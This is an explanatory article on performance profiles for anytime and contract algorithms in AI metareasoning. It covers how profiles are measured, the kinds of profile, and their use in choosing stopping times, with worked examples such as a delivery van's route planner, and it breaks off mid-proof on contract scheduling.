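# Performance profiles: how an agent can model what its own computation will achieve

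## Anytime algorithms and the idea of a performance profile

A performance profile is a prediction, based on measured runs, of how good an algorithm's answer will be after a given amount of computation. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed the idea in the late 1980s for agents (robots and programs that observe a situation and act on it) whose thinking takes long enough to affect the outcome. An agent that has a profile of its own algorithms can work out how long to think about a problem before acting, and how to divide its time among several problems.

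Such predictions matter because a correct answer that comes late can be worth less than a rough one that comes early. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a stationary robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone puts objects at irregular intervals on a part of the belt hidden behind a partition. The robot must classify and deal with each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects on it. A classifier that always took four seconds would miss any object it had only three seconds to classify, and would not benefit from the extra time if it had ten.

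Computer scientists have mostly studied how long an algorithm takes to finish, which is little help to this robot. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, suspected that they do this because they assume, for simplicity, that an unfinished solution has no value. He was concerned with medical decision-making, where a program has to calculate the probability of a disease from a network of linked symptoms and causes. For many such networks the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on the worst cases as the network grows. A program calculating the exact probability might still be running when the doctor had to act. Horvitz therefore wanted to know how good a solution a program could find in the time it had.

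### Algorithms that can stop early

Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for an algorithm that can return an answer whenever it is stopped and whose answers tend to improve the longer it runs. One example is a route planner for a delivery van. It starts with the stops in any order, then looks for pairs of legs it can exchange to shorten the route. The driver can take the current route after one second or wait a minute for a better one.

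Dean and Boddy list three characteristics of anytime algorithms. A scheduler can suspend and resume the algorithm at negligible cost, the algorithm returns some answer whenever it ends, and the answers improve with time in a well-behaved manner. They thought the last two most distinguished these algorithms from others. Many existing methods qualified, including iterative approximation in numerical analysis and search programs that look further ahead when given more time.

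An agent can only plan around an anytime algorithm that is "well-behaved", meaning that its results improve in a reasonably regular way. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, which uses "flexible" and "anytime" as names for the same kind of computation, lists the properties designers want. Partial results should gain value as the algorithm receives more time, a small cut in time should cause only a small loss of value, and the result should converge on the ideal answer given enough time. Horvitz had set out similar conditions in 1987, but conceded that computation proceeds in discrete steps, so a designer may have to settle for limiting the size of the jumps in value.

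In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished two kinds of anytime algorithm. A user can stop an interruptible algorithm without warning, as the driver can stop the route planner. A contract algorithm must receive its time limit before it starts. For example, a contract planner with a limit of one minute might spend forty seconds surveying the roads and twenty building a route. It may use the minute very well, but a driver who leaves after thirty seconds gets no route.

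A contract algorithm can serve as an interruptible one, but the user waits longer for the same answer. An agent can run the algorithm repeatedly with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, and keep the answer from the last completed run. Those runs end after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. A user who interrupts just before 15 seconds have passed gets the answer from the four-second run, and so has waited a little under four times as long as that answer needed. Once the first run is over, this ratio always stays below four.

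### What a profile records

To predict how good an answer will be, an agent needs a numerical measure of solution quality, such as closeness to the best possible answer. For the delivery van, this could be the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the current one, so a perfect route scores 1. A performance profile gives the expected quality for each amount of computation time.

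*Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) gives the example of a robot courier that delivers parcels in a simulated city. The city is a grid in which each location has a 20 percent chance of being blocked. The courier can reach its destination without a plan by heading towards it and working around obstacles as it meets them, but a planned path is more direct. In the simulations, a complete planned path averaged 1.07 times the distance between the start and the destination, while a journey without a plan took about three times as long as the distance alone would require. Boddy and Dean rounded these figures to 1 and 3 for their analysis.

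Take a destination 20 steps away and a courier that covers one step per second. Without a plan the trip takes about 60 seconds, and with a complete plan about 20, a saving of 40. If the courier has planned only the first half of the path, it covers that half in 10 seconds and the rest in 30, which saves 20. The saving grows in proportion to the planning done until the path is complete, and then it stops growing. In symbols, let *d* be the distance, *v* the courier's speed, *p* the time needed to plan one step of the path, and *t* the time spent planning:

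expected saving = 2*t* / (*vp*) while *t* is less than *pd*, and 2*d* / *v* from then on.

Plotted against *t*, this is a straight line that rises and then goes flat. Dean and Boddy had already used the name "performance profile" in their 1988 paper, which illustrated several kinds, including one of this shape. The vertical axis here shows travel time saved, but they allowed it to show any feature of the result that matters, so one algorithm can have several profiles. The curve shows an average, so a particular journey may save more or less time, and more elaborate profiles represent that spread.

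In work on optimisation software, "performance profile" has an unrelated meaning. It is a chart, introduced by Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré, that shows the share of test problems each program solves within a given multiple of the fastest program's time.

### What an answer is worth, and when

A time-dependent utility gives the value of an answer as a function of both its quality and the time it arrives. It captures how much someone gains from a better answer and loses by waiting for it, which a performance profile leaves out. Horvitz gives the example of an automated system that monitors a patient in intensive care. The patient's breathing is changing quickly, and the system must estimate the probability of a certain condition before it decides on a costly treatment.

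Horvitz combines three curves. The first is the performance profile, which shows how the precision of the estimate changes as a sampling method runs. The second gives the value of each level of precision for the treatment decision. The third is a discount factor, which a physician has assessed beforehand and which falls from one towards zero as the patient waits. Multiplying the value of the current precision by the discount factor gives the net value of answering at that moment. The system should answer when this net value peaks, because it then declines even though the estimate keeps getting more precise.

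He then supposes that the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, so that the discount falls much faster. A different method, which gains precision quickly at first and slowly afterwards, now reaches the higher peak, and the system should switch to it even though neither method's profile has changed. Horvitz used qualitative curves and no clinical data, so the example demonstrates the logic but gives no evidence of how often such a switch would be right in a hospital. It does show why it helps to store the profile and the utility separately, since a problem's urgency can change from one minute to the next while the algorithms stay the same.

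### The object level and the meta level

Deciding how long to run a planner is separate from planning. Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, distinguish three levels. The ground level is the world where the agent acts. The agent reasons about which action to take at the object level and controls that reasoning at the meta level. In the delivery van example, driving is at the ground level, shortening the route is at the object level, and choosing whether to shorten it further or set off is at the meta level. Metareasoning, or meta-level control, is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop, and performance profiles are one of its inputs.

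Metareasoning also takes time. If an agent had to decide how long to plan, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on, it would never begin. Horvitz noted that designers have to limit meta-level effort to avoid this regress. Consulting a stored performance profile is one way to keep the effort small, because most of the work is done before the problem arrives. Dean and Boddy treated the time their robot needed to schedule its own thinking as negligible, provided it had only a few events to handle at once.

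### Origins

Several groups developed these ideas within a few years of one another. Horvitz, then at Stanford, wrote in 1987 of the "timewise refinement" of results, and the work became known as flexible computation. Dean and Boddy, at Brown University, published their analysis of time-dependent planning in 1988 and described Horvitz's conclusions as entirely compatible with theirs. They left open how to obtain a profile for an algorithm built from other anytime algorithms.

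Russell and Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) presented a general theory of rational metareasoning, in which an agent chooses among computations much as it chooses among actions, by weighing the expected benefit of each (the value of computation) against the resources it uses. Zilberstein studied composite systems in his 1993 Berkeley dissertation. His 1996 survey, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, covers the control problems that arise when one system contains several anytime algorithms, with applications including robot control and real-time diagnosis. He argued that in such fields, computing the optimal answer is either infeasible or not worth the resources.

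### A profile as a model of the agent

Besides its map of the city, the courier has a model of its own ability to plan, which is its performance profile. The profile is explicit because the agent stores it as a prediction that it can look up and combine with other facts. The data come from runs of the agent's own algorithms, and the agent uses the profile to make decisions. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes the same arrangement in a medical setting, where an agent uses incomplete characterisations of its problem-solving performance to control how much effort it applies before it acts. Cox and Raja hold that an agent needs a model of itself at the meta level, and they count gathering performance data for profiles as a form of introspective monitoring.

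One may object that this is just a table with an impressive name. Engineers ran the simulations and fitted the curve, and the courier robot only looks up the result. On this view, the knowledge belongs to the engineers, and the robot knows nothing about itself.

A performance profile counts as an agent's model of its own computation because the agent uses it to decide what to do, even if someone else took the measurements. In the same way, the courier navigates by a map that surveyors drew. Suppose that planning takes three seconds per step. A full plan for the 20-step journey would then take 60 seconds and save 40, so a courier with a correct profile sets off at once. If someone doubled every figure in the profile, the courier would expect to save 80 seconds, stop to plan, and arrive 20 seconds later than it could have. Its planner would be the same, but the courier would have acted on a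 false belief about what the planner could do. A kettle, by contrast, doesn't use the figures printed on its box, so changing them would not affect how it behaves.

The engineers could have used their measurements to install the rule "never plan" instead of a profile. The rule gives the right behaviour for this courier until the courier's speed drops to half a step per second. A full plan would then save 80 seconds and still take 60 seconds to make, so the courier should plan. An agent with the profile can work this out, but an agent with only the rule can't, because it has no prediction of what planning would achieve.

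The objection does point to a real weakness, though, because an agent that did not make its own measurements may be unable to notice when they stop being true, for example in a city with far more obstacles than the simulated one. A profile also gives an agent only limited knowledge of itself, since it records how well an algorithm tends to do but not why. By contrast, Cox and Raja describe a story-understanding program, Meta-AQUA, that keeps a trace of its reasoning and uses it to explain why an attempt failed. Even so, a profile holds information that the agent could hardly get by inspecting its own program. Boddy and Dean gathered statistics because they had no way to determine how their planning algorithms would behave except by running them.

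### Language models

A language model may also offer predictions about itself, without any such statistics. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings, that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a fragment and adding it to the text, and further training turns it into an assistant that can answer questions or write programs. Reasoning models write working text before the final answer, so deciding how long to think means deciding how much to write. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's theory to that decision. A user can also ask a language model in ordinary language how likely it is to complete a task, either before it starts or partway through. The probability it gives is its success forecast. Unlike the courier's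 curve, which summarised measured runs, a success forecast comes from the same network that will attempt the task, and only a comparison with the model's actual results can establish how accurate it is.

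## Building a profile from measured runs

Boddy and Dean learned how their courier's planners behaved by running them many times in simulation. *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools* (Grass and Zilberstein, 1995) turned this kind of measurement into a standard, mostly automated procedure. The programmer supplies an algorithm that improves its answer in small steps, a function that generates random problems, and a function that scores an answer. The software then runs the algorithm on many problems, records the scores over time, and builds the profile.

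### Choosing a measure of quality

Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, distinguishes three measures of quality. Certainty is how likely the answer is to be correct, accuracy is how close it is to the exact answer, and specificity is how much detail it gives. The route planner's score, which compares its route with the shortest possible one, measures accuracy. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, illustrate specificity with a medical program that has diagnosed a penetrating injury but has not yet determined whether a sharp or a blunt instrument caused it.

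One number can combine two of these measures. Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera (2013, first published in 1998), in *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation*, describe a program that checks the temperature sensors of a power plant one at a time. For each sensor it keeps a probability *p* that the sensor is faulty, and it calculates the entropy of that probability, a standard measure of uncertainty:

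*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the program is sure either way. The program starts with every sensor at 0.5, so the average entropy starts at 1 and falls as the program becomes surer about more sensors. If two of four sensors reach a *p* of 0.01 and the others stay at 0.5, the average is 0.54. The program can calculate this average without knowing which sensors are faulty. But entropy measures only the program's confidence, so a program that is confidently wrong scores as well as one that is right. Someone building a profile can guard against this by simulating faults and comparing the program's conclusions with the truth.

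A poor measure of quality produces a misleading profile. Grass and Zilberstein profiled a sorting algorithm by the percentage of neighbouring pairs it put in the right order. A random list scores about 50 and a sorted one 100. Suppose the algorithm is sorting 200 jobs by finishing time, and has put each half in order but placed the later half first. Of the 199 neighbouring pairs, 198 are correct, so the list scores 99.5. Their next algorithm goes down the list choosing jobs, each of which must start after the previous one ends. With this list, it would choose only late jobs and leave the early part of the schedule empty.

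The measure is at least quick to calculate. An agent that checks its progress has to score intermediate answers while it works, and Grass and Zilberstein warn that a complicated quality function may take too long for that.

### Sampling problems and recording runs

The sample problems should resemble the ones the agent will face. In *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, Larson and Sandholm (2004) built profiles of a program that plans routes for delivery trucks, using records from a dispatch centre with 15 trucks and 300 deliveries. They set aside 90 deliveries for testing the profiles and made 1,000 training problems, each with 60 deliveries drawn at random from the other 210. They ended each training run once the program had gone 250 steps without finding an improvement.

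Grass and Zilberstein's software first does a few pilot runs to estimate how long the algorithm takes to finish, which determines how large and how fine a table it needs. It then runs the algorithm in short steps, scoring the answer after each one, until the run ends. For the sorting algorithm, they ran 200 trials on lists of 200 entries and used a table with 20 times and 20 quality levels. Each of the 400 cells holds the number of runs that had reached that quality at that time.

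Suppose that someone measures the delivery van's route planner on five problems and scores its route after 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds:

| Run | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

### Averages, distributions and bounds

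The bottom row is the expected profile. If Pr(*q* | *t*) is the probability of quality *q* after time *t*, the expected profile is the sum over all quality levels:

*Q*(*t*) = Σ *q* × Pr(*q* | *t*)

An expected profile stores one number for each time, the average quality, which a small sample can estimate roughly. After four seconds, the five scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the standard error of their average (the typical error from having so few runs) is about 0.02. An expected profile is enough when an answer's worth rises in proportion to its quality, because the average worth then depends only on the average quality.

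Suppose the van needs a route scoring at least 0.90 to finish its deliveries before the shops close. After eight seconds of planning, the average score is exactly 0.90, but runs A and E reached only 0.85, so the van would have been late on two of the five days. After four seconds, the average is below 0.90, but runs B and C had already met the requirement. Greenwald and Zilberstein make the same point about travel plans: two plans with the same expected length can have different chances of getting someone there before a deadline.

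An agent facing a threshold like this needs the whole distribution, Pr(*q* | *t*), called a probabilistic performance profile. For the route planner after four seconds, the probability is 0.4 for a quality of 0.80, 0.2 for 0.85 and 0.4 for 0.90. Probabilities take far more runs to estimate than averages do. An estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.22 after five runs and still about 0.035 after 200.

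A third option is to keep only the bounds, *Q*min(*t*) and *Q*max(*t*), the lowest and highest quality to expect at each time. This takes two numbers per time and suits an agent that must plan for the worst case. In the table, the bounds after four seconds are 0.80 and 0.90. However, a later run could score below the lowest score so far. If the next problem comes from the same source as the first five, there is a one in six chance that its score will be the lowest of the six, ignoring ties. With 200 earlier runs the chance falls to one in 201, but it never reaches zero. Guaranteeing a lower bound requires analysing the algorithm, for example by proving that the error of an approximation stays below some limit.

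### Profiles that depend on the input

The algorithm that chooses jobs from a sorted list does better when the list is well sorted. Its conditional performance profile therefore has two arguments, the quality of the input and the computation time:

*Q*out = *Q*(*q*in, *t*)

A more detailed version keeps the distribution Pr(*q*out | *q*in, *t*). An agent needs one of the two versions when one algorithm works on another's output. Zilberstein's example is an automated repair system that diagnoses a fault and then works out a treatment. A poor diagnosis limits how good the treatment can be, however long the system works on it.

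Each level of input quality requires its own set of runs. Grass and Zilberstein measured the job-choosing algorithm at input qualities of 50, 70, 90, 95, 97 and 99. They didn't go below 50 because a random list already scores that, and they chose most of the levels near the top because they needed more accurate data there. With 20 times and 20 quality levels for each input quality, the record would grow from 400 counts for one input quality to 2,400 for all six. For the same computation time, the results also varied much more when the input was poorly sorted, so an average describes the algorithm less accurately for those inputs.

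### Profiles that depend on progress so far

All of these profiles make a prediction before the run begins. An agent that checks on an algorithm during a run can use a dynamic performance profile, which Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, define as

Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*ᵢ, Δ*t*),

the probability of reaching quality *q*ⱼ by running for a further time Δ*t* when the current quality is *q*ᵢ. In the table, runs B, D and E all stood at 0.75 after two seconds. Two seconds later they had reached 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. On this evidence, a planner at 0.75 with two more seconds has a one in three chance of each result.

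With 20 quality levels, a dynamic profile has up to 400 probabilities to estimate for each value of Δ*t*. Any two measurements from a run show how quality changed over an interval, so each run supplies several observations. Even so, five runs are far too few, because the runs have to pass through each quality level often enough to give reliable counts.

The formula also treats all runs at the same quality alike, however they got there. This is the Markov assumption. Hansen and Zilberstein think it is usually adequate, but concede that current quality is sometimes a poor predictor of further improvement. In the route planner's case, for example, runs A and E reached 0.80 after four seconds and gained only 0.05 in the next four. Run C reached 0.80 after two seconds and gained 0.10 in the next two. A dynamic profile pools these runs, so it makes the same forecast for a planner that is still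 improving quickly as for one that has nearly finished.

Larson and Sandholm avoid the Markov assumption by storing the runs as a tree. Each branch is a sequence of qualities, and the forecast depends on the whole sequence so far. They compared the tree with an expected profile and with a table based on the Markov assumption, using each to decide when to stop the algorithm. They scored each method by dividing the lowest total cost possible in hindsight by the cost actually incurred, so a perfect score is 1. On 500 new truck-routing problems, at the price of computing time where each method did worst, the tree scored 0.93, the expected profile 0.68 and the table 0.13. On 5,000 factory-scheduling problems, their worst scores were about 0.99, 0.95 and 0.07, respectively.

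The table did worst even though it held more information than the average. Larson and Sandholm found that it did not distinguish runs that had levelled off from runs that were still improving, so it often allowed too much computing. Their measure of quality, the total length of the routes, probably made this worse, because the same length could mean a nearly perfect answer to one problem and a poor one to another. Their result is good evidence against using the Markov assumption with such a measure, but weaker evidence against dynamic profiles that score an answer relative to the best one.

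Trees also need a lot of data. The truck-routing tree had 551 quality levels and 1,943 time steps, which allow an astronomical number of sequences, so Larson and Sandholm stored only those that occurred in their 1,000 runs. When they used fewer training runs, as few as 50, all the methods got worse, but the tree still performed best.

### Tables and fitted curves

A table needs discrete quality levels. Hansen and Zilberstein note that finer levels make a profile more accurate but take more space. Finer levels also leave fewer runs in each cell, while coarse levels can hide progress. If a single level covered qualities from 0.80 up to 0.90, runs A and E would appear to gain nothing between four and eight seconds.

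The alternative is to fit a curve, such as

*Q*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αt*),

where *α* controls how quickly quality rises. A curve takes up almost no space, gives predictions for times that nobody measured, and lets an agent find the best stopping time with ordinary calculus. But the algorithm may not follow the chosen shape. If *α* is set so that the curve passes through the route planner's average of 0.60 after one second, it predicts 0.84 after two seconds and 0.97 after four. The measured averages are 0.75 and 0.85. This curve always approaches 1, whereas the planner seems to level off near 0.90. Multiplying the formula by 0.90 and fitting it to the same point brings the predictions down to 0.80 and 0.89, which is closer but still too high.

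### Estimating the value of further computation

When nobody knows the best possible answer, an agent cannot tell how much it could gain by continuing to compute. Horsch and Poole's *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013, first published in 1999) used recorded runs to estimate this gain for influence diagrams, which are graphs that represent one or more decisions, the uncertain facts that bear on them and the value of each outcome. The solution to an influence diagram is a policy, which assigns an action to every combination of observations.

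Their algorithm starts with a policy that ignores all observations. At each step, it makes one part of the policy depend on one more observation. It can always calculate the value of its current policy, but it doesn't know the value of the best one. To predict that value, Horsch and Poole generated 100 random influence diagrams, each with a single two-way decision and eight two-valued uncertain facts, which made them small enough to solve exactly. They took one reading from each run, after the tenth step, so that the readings would be independent of one another. The algorithm needed about 60 steps on average to find the best policy, so at step ten it still had some way to go. The readings gave them this equation:

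estimated best value = 0.1328 + 0.8415*V* + 0.1753*H*

Here *V* is the value of the current policy, and *H* is a score the algorithm already uses to decide which part of the policy to refine next. For a given situation, *H* is the value of the second-best action divided by the value of the best, multiplied by the probability of the situation. Horsch and Poole also tried curved surfaces, which fitted the 100 readings closely, but rejected them because the surfaces gave values below 0 or above 1 outside the range of the data.

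The agent then divides the remaining gain evenly among the *n* refinements available:

estimated gain from one step = (estimated best value − *V*) / *n*

For example, if *V* is 0.50, *H* is 0.20 and there are 20 possible refinements, the estimated best value is 0.589 and one step is worth about 0.0044. The agent should stop if the computation for a step would lose more value than that. Dividing the gain evenly among the steps is crude, as Horsch and Poole recognised, because some steps only help once later ones are done. If the right action depends on whether two switches are in the same position, for instance, observing one switch is useless until the agent has observed the other.

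They tested the method on 16 much larger problems, in which an agent has ten steps to reach a goal in a maze. The problems combined four mazes with four agents that differed in how reliable their sensors and movements were. An agent scored 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The algorithm ran for 30 steps on each problem, which took 20.6 minutes on average.

In all 16 cases, the final estimate was higher than the value of the best known policy, by an average of 0.132. Better policies might exist for 14 of the problems, which could explain part of this gap. But in the other two, the best policy was known to be worth exactly 1, so the estimates of 1.07 and 1.08 were impossible. Horsch and Poole then fitted a second equation to runs on 40 smaller mazes. This reduced the average gap to 0.073 and the two impossible estimates to 1.04 and 1.05.

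Horsch and Poole illustrated the effect on stopping with one of the maze problems and an assumed penalty that grew with each step. Stopping after three steps would have been best, but the first equation would have kept the algorithm running until step ten and the second until step six. They called their results preliminary, and one example is weak evidence of how much harm such overruns usually do. The comparison of the two equations is more informative, because the problems and the algorithm stayed the same and only the training data changed.

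### How profiles go wrong

When the sample of problems is unrepresentative, the profile's errors mostly go in the same direction. Horsch and Poole's estimates were too optimistic, and became less so when the training problems were more like the test problems. A profile of the route planner measured on 20-stop routes would probably be too optimistic for 200 stops. Greenwald and Zilberstein suggest either grouping similar problems and building a profile for each group, or adding a dimension such as problem size to the profile, both of which require more runs.

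Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, point out that building a profile often means solving more than a thousand problems to completion, which could take days or weeks if the problems are complex. The hardest problems may take too long to finish, and leaving them out would make the algorithm look better than it is. Even a profile built from a perfectly representative sample may not fit a particular problem well. Svegliato and colleagues therefore prefer to predict an algorithm's progress from the current run.

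A change of hardware affects the results differently. On a computer half as fast, the route planner would take twice as long to reach each level of quality. After four seconds it would average 0.75, which it used to reach in two seconds, instead of the 0.85 the profile predicts. Doubling the times in the profile would correct it. An agent can avoid this problem by measuring computation in steps, as Larson and Sandholm did, and timing a step on the current machine when it needs an answer in seconds. This works less well if the new machine is short of memory, because large problems may then slow down much more than small ones. A change to the algorithm itself requires new measurements.

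Quality is hard to measure when it is defined relative to the best answer. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of two sets of stops whose shortest possible tours have lengths 100 and 250. A tour of length 250 is optimal for the second set but 2.5 times the shortest length for the first, so length alone is a poor guide to how much the planner could still improve the tour. Dividing the shortest possible length by the current length would account for this difference, but an agent usually doesn't know the shortest length when it is planning.

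Svegliato and colleagues replace the shortest length with a lower bound on it. For a tour, they use the length of the shortest network of roads that links all the stops, which a computer can find quickly. No tour can be shorter, because removing one leg from a tour leaves a network that still links all the stops. If the bound is 80 and the shortest tour is 100, a perfect tour scores 0.80. Runs therefore level off below 1, at a different score for each problem, and the agent can't tell from the score alone whether the planner has finished or is stuck.

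Finally, quality sometimes falls during a run, and an average can hide this. If one run drops from 0.60 to 0.50 while another climbs from 0.60 to 0.90, the expected profile rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The fall is visible only in the individual runs or in a dynamic profile, which includes the probability of moving to a lower quality. For the delivery van, the solution is to keep the shortest route found so far and return it. Doing the same would be a mistake for the program that checks sensors. When new readings raise the probability that a sensor is faulty from 0.1 to 0.5, its entropy rises from 0.47 to 1, so the measured quality falls. Returning to the earlier answer would restore the score, but it would discard the evidence from the new readings.

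## Using a profile to decide how long to think

An agent can use a performance profile and a time-dependent utility to decide in advance how long to run an algorithm. For each running time, it takes the expected value of the answer and subtracts the utility lost by waiting for it. It then chooses the running time with the highest result.

### Choosing a time limit

Suppose that a route of quality *q* is worth 100*q* points to the delivery van, and that each second of planning costs 4 points. The utility after *t* seconds is

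*U* = 100*q* − 4*t*

The table shows the results of this formula for the route planner's average scores, both in the original case and on a busier day when each second subtracts 10 points.

| Planning time | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Utility at 4 points a second | 56 | 67 | 69 | 58 |
| Utility at 10 points a second | 50 | 55 | 45 | 10 |

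On the ordinary day the van should plan for four seconds, and on the busy day it should set off after two.

When the van needs a route scoring at least 0.90, the agent has to use the whole distribution instead of the averages. Suppose that such a route earns 100 points and a worse one earns nothing. Two of the five measured runs had reached 0.90 after four seconds, and three had after eight. At 4 points a second, stopping after four seconds has an expected utility of 40 − 16 = 24, and stopping after eight has 60 − 32 = 28, so the van should now plan for eight seconds. In general, the agent adds up the utility of every possible quality, weighted by its probability:

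expected utility at time *t* = Σ Pr(*q* | *t*) × *U*(*q*, *t*)

Zilberstein uses the time that maximises this sum as the initial limit for a contract algorithm.

An agent with a fitted curve can use calculus to find the best time to stop, which is when the points gained from another instant of planning equal the points lost to delay. If each second of delay loses 4 points, the fitted curve that levels off at 0.90, 0.90 × (1 − 3^(−*t*)), puts the best time at about 2.9 seconds and the utility at about 75. A straight line between the measured averages gives a utility of only about 68 at that time, so the curve is wrong by about seven points. However, an agent that used the curve would lose only about one point compared with stopping after four seconds. Utility changes slowly near its peak, so a profile can be noticeably wrong and still lead to a good decision.

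A time limit set in advance suits problems whose urgency the agent can predict. Zilberstein's examples are chess, where the position doesn't change while a player thinks, and objects that move at constant speed. He contrasts these with intensive care, stock trading and driving on a highway, where events can change the value of an answer without warning. Even when the urgency is predictable, if results vary a lot from one problem to the next, an agent may do better by checking its progress as it computes and revising the limit.

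### The value of computation

An agent can also decide one step at a time. In Russell and Wefald's theory, the value of a computation is the expected utility of acting after it, minus the expected utility of acting now. For an algorithm with a performance profile, this is

value of computation = *U*(*t* + Δ*t*) − *U*(*t*)

where *U*(*t*) is the expected utility of stopping at time *t*, with the cost of time already deducted. On the ordinary day, planning for a second second is worth 67 − 56 = 11 points, and going on from two seconds to four is worth 2. Going on from four to eight is worth −11, so the van should stop at four.

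This rule finds the best stopping time when returns diminish. Zilberstein proves this for very short steps, if the expected worth of the answer rises ever more slowly and each further moment of delay loses more value than the last. If the next step would add less value than the delay loses, so would every later step, because later steps add less and their delay loses more.

Without diminishing returns, an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Suppose the van can take a coast road worth 10 points or a hill road with two old bridges. The hill road is worth 18 points if both bridges can carry the loaded van and nothing otherwise. Each bridge has an even chance of being strong enough. The planner can calculate whether a given bridge is, but each calculation takes half a point off the score.

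Before any calculation, the hill road is worth 18 × 0.25 = 4.5 points on average, so the van would take the coast road. If the planner finds that one bridge is strong enough, the hill road is worth 9 points, still less than the coast road's 10. The van would take the coast road whatever the result, so a single calculation gains nothing and loses half a point. An agent looking one step ahead would therefore set off along the coast without calculating.

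The planner would do better to check one bridge, and check the other only if the first is strong enough. This gives a one in four chance of finding a road worth 8 points more, which is a gain of 2 points on average. The planner always makes the first calculation and makes the second half the time, so the calculations subtract 0.75 points on average and the net gain is 1.25.

*Selecting Computations* (2012) explains that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because an agent often needs more than one computation to change its mind. An agent following the rule may also choose the wrong computation, but the paper proves that the agent never continues when the best policy would stop.

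The same work gives an upper limit on how much computing is worthwhile. On average, the best policy performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. Perfect information means knowing everything relevant without any penalty. In the bridge example, it is worth 2 points and each calculation has a penalty of 0.5 points, so the limit is 2 / 0.5 = 4 calculations. The best policy uses 1.5 on average.

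An agent with a single profile can avoid the problem by comparing all the times in its table instead of only the next one, which takes a few subtractions. Avoiding it is much harder when the agent can choose among many computations, because ten possible computations at each of five steps make 100,000 sequences. A game-playing program faces this kind of choice whenever it decides which line of play to examine next.

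In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald applied the one-step rule to a game-playing program, MGSS*, which chose each search step as if it were the last before the move. They showed that this assumption fails in general, yet in Othello MGSS* soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. MGSS* also examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions with the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. The position count excludes the time spent choosing which positions to examine, and results from Othello alone are limited evidence about other problems.

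### When the agent doesn't know its deadline

An agent that may have to act at any moment can still use a contract algorithm by running it repeatedly and doubling the time limit each time. Because the time spent on successive runs adds up, the agent may take up to four times as long to reach a given quality as it would with a single run whose deadline was known in advance.

Runs of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^*k* seconds take 2^(*k*+1) − 1 seconds in total. The next run lasts 2^(*k*+1) seconds, so it ends at 2^(*k*+2) − 1. Until then, the best finished answer comes from the run of 2^*k* seconds. The worst moment for an interruption is just before the next run ends, when the time elapsed divided by the length of the longest finished run is almost

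(2^(*k*+2) − 1) / 2^*k* = 4 − 1/2^*k*

which is always less than 4. Just after a run ends, the ratio is a little below 2, so over time it moves back and forth between about 2 and about 4.

The largest value of this ratio is the acceleration ratio of the schedule. A computer four times as fast would make up for the loss entirely. In a fault-diagnosis system that Zilberstein describes, the actual slowdown was only about a factor of 2.

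The agent's performance profile shows how much the delay lowers quality. If the route planner were a contract algorithm with the same average scores, an interruption just before seven seconds would leave the van with a route from the two-second run, which averages 0.75. A single seven-second run would average between 0.85 and 0.90.

Doubling is a compromise between two kinds of waste. If the limits grow slowly, the agent spends more time on short runs that longer ones soon replace. If they grow quickly, it can lose more time on an unfinished run. When each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the acceleration ratio is

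*a*² / (*a* − 1)

as Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, note. The ratio is 4.5 when *a* is 1.5, 4 when *a* is 2, and 4.5 again when *a* is 3.

The formula doesn't show whether an irregular sequence of limits could do better. Zilberstein, François Charpillet and Philippe Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) that no sequence on a single processor has an acceleration ratio below four. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) gives a more general proof, which is short when there is only one processor.

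Let *S*ₖ be the total time that the first *k* runs take, and let *r* be the acceleration ratio. Run *k* then lasts *S*ₖ − *S*ₖ₋₁. Just before run *k* + 1 ends, the agent has used almost *S*ₖ₊₁ seconds and its best answer comes from run *k*, so

*S*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *r* (*S*ₖ − *S*ₖ₋₁)

Let *g*ₖ = *S*ₖ₊₁ / *S*ₖ, the factor by which the total time grows. Dividing both sides by *S*ₖ gives

*g*ₖ ≤ *r* (1 − 1/*g*ₖ₋₁)

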